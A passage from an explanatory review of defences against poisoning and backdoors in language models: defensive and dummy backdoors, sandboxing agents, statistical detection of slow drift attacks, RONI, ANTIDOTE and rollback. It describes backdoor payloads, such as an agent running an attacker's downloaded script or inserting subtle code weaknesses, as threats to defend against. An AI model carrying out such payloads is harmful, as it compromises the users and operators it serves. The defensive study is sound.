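The last column of the table shows *defensive poisoning*, Kim and Lee's method. The developer plants several known triggers during fine-tuning, each paired with a string of random words as its payload, then trains the model to answer normally when those triggers appear. In the main tests, on models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, this cut the attacker's success rate below 4% in every case. The developer's payloads were nothing like the attacker's, and the planted triggers were short, meaningless strings that resembled only the rare word among the attacker's four triggers.

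Training the model to ignore the developer's triggers seems to weaken its response to the attacker's trigger because the model learns both in partly the same way. Before the removal stage, the developer's triggers sometimes produced the attacker's payload, and the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the random words. The two kinds of trigger also changed the model's activations in overlapping directions.

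The result depends heavily on how many triggers the developer plants. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, planting two or four triggers reduced the success rate of all four attacks to below 2%. With one planted trigger, the sentence-structure attack still worked 99.1% of the time, and with six, the attacks succeeded between 38.5% and 97.2% of the time. Kim and Lee suggest that planting too many triggers trains the model to give a special response to anything odd. This dependence on the number of triggers is a serious practical problem because a developer can check only whether the planted triggers have gone, not whether the attacker's have.

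The defence also made the models somewhat less useful. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model followed 90.4% of ordinary instructions correctly when trained on clean data. After the attacks that taught it to be rude, and with the defence applied, it followed between 76.6% and 81.2%. Most of that loss came from the poison, but the defence added between one and six percentage points. The attacker had poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than in most of the attacks described earlier, and it isn't clear how well the defence would work against a few dozen poisoned examples.

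Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, took a similar approach that also works on a model someone else has trained. They plant a backdoor with the same payload as the suspected one. For example, a developer worried about a trigger that unlocks harmful answers would plant a second trigger with the same effect, then train the model to refuse when that trigger appears. They found that different triggers with the same payload changed the later layers' activations in similar directions, even when one was a word and the other a writing style. Removing the planted backdoor substantially reduced the success of the unknown one. However, the developer has to guess the attacker's aim correctly and, at least temporarily, teach the model the harmful behaviour.

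### Restricting what an agent can do

A backdoor's payload causes harm only when the agent carries it out, so an operator can block the harmful action without knowing what triggered it. Hu and colleagues consider blocking actions more practical than trying to guarantee clean data, though they did not test this approach against their backdoor.

The payload downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The download fails if the agent works in a *sandbox* (an isolated environment) with no internet access. If the agent needs the internet, the operator can allow connections only to approved addresses. Giving the agent only the permissions its task requires won't stop the script from running, but it limits which files the script can read or change. A separate program can also check each command before it runs and ask a person to approve the risky ones.

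These measures are particularly useful against natural triggers, such as ordinary file paths. An operator could delete strange strings from everything the agent reads, but not file paths, because the agent needs them to do its work.

Some legitimate tasks look just like the payload. Setting up a new server often involves downloading a script and running it, and a person who approves such commands all day may well approve the attacker's too. Restricting the agent to a list of approved addresses is stricter, but someone has to maintain the list, and the agent can't do tasks that need an unlisted address.

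Checking actions also does little against a payload of ordinary work done badly. Hu and colleagues are especially concerned about a coding agent that adds a subtle weakness tailored to each program it edits. No single command would look dangerous, so the operator would have to rely on reviewing and testing the code as if an untrusted programmer had written it.

Restrictions can also help during training. Blocking the models' internet access would have stopped clean reinforcement learning from strengthening the backdoor that Lai, Carlini and colleagues studied.

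## How can slow drift be noticed and reversed?

A drift attack has no secret cue, so anyone who asks about the right subject can see the changed answers. The drift is still easy to miss because each update changes the answers only slightly, and legitimate changes in the data alter them too. Noticing it therefore depends on what the developer compares and how many questions the comparison covers.

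### Half a point at a time

Suppose a developer asks an assistant 1,000 questions that each require a choice between two companies' products, and the assistant picks each company about half the time. The measured share has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. When the developer compares two versions of the assistant, both measurements have this error, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points. By the usual convention, a difference counts as real if it exceeds about two standard errors, or 4.4 points here.

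Now suppose an attacker shifts the answers by half a point towards one company at every update.

| Updates | Total shift | Standard errors from the first version | Standard errors from the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 points | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 4.5 points | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 10 points | 4.5 | 0.2 |

After 20 updates, comparing the model with a frozen copy of its first version clearly shows the shift. A developer who compares each version only with the one before it would get an alarm about 5.6% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected if nothing had changed. To detect the half-percentage-point shift from a single update four times in five, the developer would need about 157,000 questions.

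These figures are calculated as if every answer were an independent random draw. If the assistant usually gives the same answer to the same question, the developer can compare the versions question by question, which removes much of the chance variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that the same version gave different answers to the same question 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. If chance made two versions' answers differ no more often than that, the standard error on 1,000 shared questions would be 0.5 to 0.8 points. A half-point step would still be too small to distinguish from chance, but about 9,000 to 22,000 questions would be enough to detect it.

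None of the studies of changing models reviewed in *A Calibrated Instrument* states the smallest change it could have detected. Without that figure, a report of "no drift" could mean that the model was stable or only that the test was too short to detect a change.

### Freezing everything else

Developers often have a language model judge the answers to a fixed set of test questions. If the judge drifts, the test is of little use, even though the questions stay the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used GPT-4o as an evaluator. Eight runs in May 2026 showed a strong effect, averaging 1.18 on the study's scale. Eight identical runs in June all gave exactly zero, although the researchers had requested the same dated version of GPT-4o.

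They concluded that a silent update to the model was the only plausible explanation, but there may be others. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a model's answers in June and August under the same version name. It warns that fixed parameters don't guarantee fixed behaviour, because the software that runs the model can change. In June the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs, but under the later settings it always did. One component of its bias halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change.

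To measure drift, a developer can save the old model with its settings and software, and use the same saved judge model for every comparison. The latest version of the assistant is a particularly poor judge of its own drift because it may have acquired the same slant. Customers who use a model over the internet can't save a copy of it, but they can save its answers to a fixed set of questions and have one judge score the old and new answers together.

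The baseline also has to predate the attack. If the first saved version had already shifted by five points, later comparisons would show only the shift after that.

### Choosing questions when the subject is unknown

Averaging scores across a broad test can hide a shift in one subject. If 1,000 questions are split evenly across 100 subjects, a ten-point shift on one subject moves the overall average by only 0.1 points. Looking at that subject alone doesn't help much, because with only ten questions, the measured shift has a standard error of about 22 points.

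The developer could ask 1,000 questions on each subject, but then about five of the 100 subjects would raise a false alarm at every update. Keeping the chance of any false alarm near 5% would mean raising the threshold to about 7.8 points, which the attack in the example would take 16 updates to reach. Screening many subjects and then retesting the suspicious ones with new questions takes fewer questions. Chance differences will mostly disappear on the retest, while real ones should remain.

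The developer can guess some of the subjects to test from what an attacker might want, starting with companies, governments, politicians and the developer itself. Swapping the names in otherwise identical questions, as Graf and colleagues did with car makers, produces many tests with little effort and doesn't require anyone to decide which company is better. Habits such as flattery or skipping security checks need their own tests. The developer can also find subjects in the incoming data, such as one that has suddenly begun to attract ratings from new accounts.

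*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, recommends testing every update on both a persistent set of questions and a fresh one. The persistent set lets developers compare versions over time. The fresh set can cover subjects the persistent set misses, and it guards against misleading results from a model that has learned the old questions from its training data.

*RADE* also proposes a simple measure of drift between versions *t* and *t* + 1:

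*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g* is the type of outcome a request *x* leads to, such as an answer, a refusal or a referral to a person. *D* is the share of requests for which that type changes from one version to the next, and the developer can inspect those requests. But *D* is zero if an assistant still answers every question and now recommends a different company, so *RADE* also scores the answers themselves. To look for slow drift, a developer should also calculate *D* against a frozen version, not just the previous one.

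### Telling an attack from honest change

A boiling-frog attack can be mistaken for natural data drift because it changes a model gradually. According to 2025 guidance from CISA, the National Security Agency and partner agencies, gradual changes in a system's performance are more likely to be natural drift, and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. This rule of thumb is reasonable for crude poisoning, but it would misclassify a boiling-frog attack as drift. The guidance's remedy for drift, regular retraining on current data, would then train the model on more poisoned data.

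Abrupt changes can also have harmless causes. One of the guidance's examples of data drift is a measurement that switches from miles to kilometres. The speed of a change is therefore weak evidence for or against poisoning, and its source is more useful. A growing preference for a product looks genuine if it comes from many unrelated users after a new version goes on sale, but suspicious if it disappears when the developer leaves a few hundred accounts out of the data.

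Zhu and colleagues' defence against accumulative poisoning compares the current model's outputs with those of an older copy, which may be another way to notice drift. The difference grew for all pictures as they used older copies, but it grew more for poisoned pictures than for clean ones or for photographs of house numbers, which they used to represent a natural change in the data.

The poison stood out because the attacker had tuned it to the current model's exact parameters, so it fitted older copies of the model less well. A user who rewards slanted answers doesn't tune their ratings this way, so this test might not distinguish them from honest ones.

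### Rejecting data that make a trusted test worse

Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, describes Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), the defence mentioned in the first section that discards messages that harm a spam filter. For each new message, RONI trains one small filter on 100 known messages and another on the same messages plus the new one, then compares the two filters on 100 other messages. It repeats this with three different samples. It also tests 50 ordinary messages in the same way to learn how much harm is normal, and rejects the new message if its effect is more than three standard deviations worse than the typical effect of an ordinary message.

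Against the strongest dictionary attack, RONI raised the share of legitimate mail the filter recognised from 4.6% to 95%. With no attack, RONI still threw out about 3% of messages, and the filter recognised less legitimate mail (95%, down from 97%) but more spam (87%, up from 80%). RONI also needs a lot of computing, since it trains several filters for every message.

Nelson warns that RONI may slow learning. When a new kind of spam appears, it may resemble legitimate mail more than it resembles old spam, so training on it makes the filter worse at classifying the known messages. RONI would then reject the examples the filter needs.

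A drift attack is a hard case for RONI because each poisoned message may do no more harm than an ordinary one. Testing a week's data together would make the combined effect easier to see, but the developer would have to reject the whole week or search it for the cause. The test messages must also come from before the attack. In Nelson's experiments they came from the existing training inbox, which would also contain poisoned messages after months of drift.

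### Statistics that a minority can't move far

ANTIDOTE, the defence that Rubinstein and colleagues built against the boiling-frog attack, changes how the network detector measures variation. The original detector used variance, which a few extreme values can dominate because it depends on squared distances. ANTIDOTE uses the *median absolute deviation*, which is the median of the values' distances from their own median. Making a few extreme values more extreme doesn't change it. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold with a distribution that allows for more large deviations than the bell curve the original used.

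On clean traffic, ANTIDOTE worked almost as well as the original detector. Against poison added in a single week, it missed about half as many attacks as the original. In the slow attack, where traffic grew 2% a week, the original missed more than half of attacks after ten weeks, while ANTIDOTE missed fewer than 20%.

With 5% or 15% growth, ANTIDOTE's miss rate peaked after a few weeks and then fell. The attacker's extra traffic had become so conspicuous that the detector rejected more and more of it, which made the following week's training data cleaner. With 1% or 2% growth, ANTIDOTE rejected only about 9% of the extra traffic throughout, compared with about 5% for the original detector. Its miss rate kept rising slowly, though it seemed to be levelling off. The most patient attackers therefore still made progress, but much more slowly.

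The weekly tests used simulated traffic with no long-term trend, so they don't show how well ANTIDOTE would follow legitimate changes in traffic. It would probably adapt slowly, because a median largely ignores a new pattern until it makes up about half the data, whether the pattern comes from an attacker or a popular new video service. Nelson also leaves open how well ANTIDOTE would withstand poison designed specifically against it.

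### Limiting each contributor

In Kloft and Laskov's analysis of a simple detector, the furthest an attacker could move it depended on the attacker's share of new data. A developer can limit that share by capping how much each contributor counts. Suppose 990 honest users each rate one answer a week, while ten attackers each rate 110. The attackers supply 53% of the ratings. If the developer counts at most five ratings per account each week, the attackers' share falls to 4.8%.

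With the cap, the attackers would need 220 accounts instead of ten to supply as many ratings as before. Its effectiveness therefore depends on the checks on new accounts. The cap should also apply within each subject, not just across all ratings.

Trusting a web claim only if many sites carry it, as suggested earlier, also limits each contributor's influence. Both rules slow adaptation to real change. News often starts with one source, and the few users who submit many ratings may be the first to notice a new problem, but the developer would have to wait for others to confirm it.

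Developers can also limit how far any one batch of data moves the model, which is known as *gradient clipping*. Drift attacks already use examples that each have a small effect, and Zhu and colleagues point out that an attacker can get around clipping with such examples. They also point out that clipping slows training.

### Waiting before training

*Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) distinguishes systems that update after every example from those that store new data in a buffer and retrain periodically. A buffer gives the developer time to inspect data before it affects the model. *Curie* removes buffered examples whose labels disagree with those of similar examples. This catches an attacker who flips labels, but it can miss a drift attacker, who can send examples whose labels look reasonable.

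The delay also gives the developer time to find bad data before training on it. Moderators may ban an account, editors may revert a page, or customers may complain, and the developer can then delete the related data. If nobody discovers anything, a four-week delay only makes the drift start four weeks later. The delay also leaves a spam filter four weeks behind genuine changes in the mail, and spammers change their messages faster than that.

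A developer can limit the risk by training only a small, temporary component on new data immediately and updating the main model later. For example, a spam filter could block a newly reported message today, but not use the report to train its main model until next month.

### Tracing a shift to its data

Once a developer has confirmed a shift, they need to find when it began. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) defines a behavioural shift as a change larger than a chosen threshold, and suggests *change-point detection*, a statistical search for the point in a series of saved versions where behaviour changed. This works best for sudden changes, because steady drift has no single step to find. For steady drift, the developer should fit a line that is flat at first and then rises, and should treat the estimated start as uncertain by several updates.

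The developer can then look for the examples responsible. The gradient formula that earlier sections used for backdoors also gives a rough estimate of how much one training example *z* contributed:

influence of *z* ≈ Σ ηₜ(*v*ₜ · *b*ₜ)

Here *v*ₜ is the gradient of the loss on the slanted answer, *b*ₜ is the gradient of the loss on *z*, and ηₜ is the learning rate. The sum runs over the training steps that used *z*. A large positive total means that training on *z* made the slanted answer more likely.

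In practice, the developer has to estimate this from a few saved versions, and calculating gradients for billions of documents takes a lot of computation. Drift is also hard to trace to individual examples. If 20,000 ratings produced a ten-point shift, each contributed an average of 0.0005 points, far too little for any one rating to stand out. Adding up the estimates by account, supplier, website or week could reveal a pattern that isn't visible in individual ratings.

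This requires the provenance records described earlier. CISA and its partners recommend keeping them in a signed, append-only database, verifying its certificate at the start of every training run, and stopping the run for an audit if the check fails. They acknowledge that developers may have to delete old material, which can conflict with keeping a complete history.

An influence estimate only suggests a cause. To test it, the developer can retrain once without the suspected group and, for comparison, once without a random group of the same size. If only the first run removes the slant, the suspected group was probably responsible. That doesn't prove bad intent, since honest enthusiasts could have the same effect.

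### Going back

The simplest remedy is to restore an old version, but the developer has to know which one is clean. In the example above, suppose the test flags the ninth update. Version 8 already contains four points of the attacker's shift, even though it passed the same test. Restoring the first version would remove the whole shift, along with everything the model had legitimately learned since.

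Rollback also fails if the developer then retrains on data that the drifted model helped to choose, as happened with the network detector. The developer therefore needs to restore the old data filter as well as the old model, and use the filter to check all data that arrived after the drift is suspected to have started. The old filter will reject some legitimate new data, so someone has to review what it rejects.

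Retraining a spam filter without the suspect data may take minutes. Repeating the pretraining of a large language model could be very expensive, but if the poison came through user ratings, the developer can keep the pretrained model and repeat only the post-training. Poison in web text is more expensive to undo. If the developer can identify only the subject of the poisoned text and not its source, they may end up deleting far more than the poisoned text, as Bergmanis and colleagues did when they removed whole topics from their Russian data.

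The developer could instead try to train the shift away. CISA and its partners suggest collecting examples of biased output and using reinforcement learning to undo some of the measured bias. This takes less work than starting again. Tian and Rizoiu also found that true statements about the same subject can suppress planted false ones. But *Conditional misalignment* showed that bad behaviour can still return in response to particular cues after corrective training. Normal answers to the original test questions would therefore not prove that the shift had gone.

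Restoring one model may not be enough, because other models may have started from the shifted one or learned from its answers, and they could bring the slant back into later training data. The guidance recommends tracking the training data behind each line of models, so that the developer would know which models to check.
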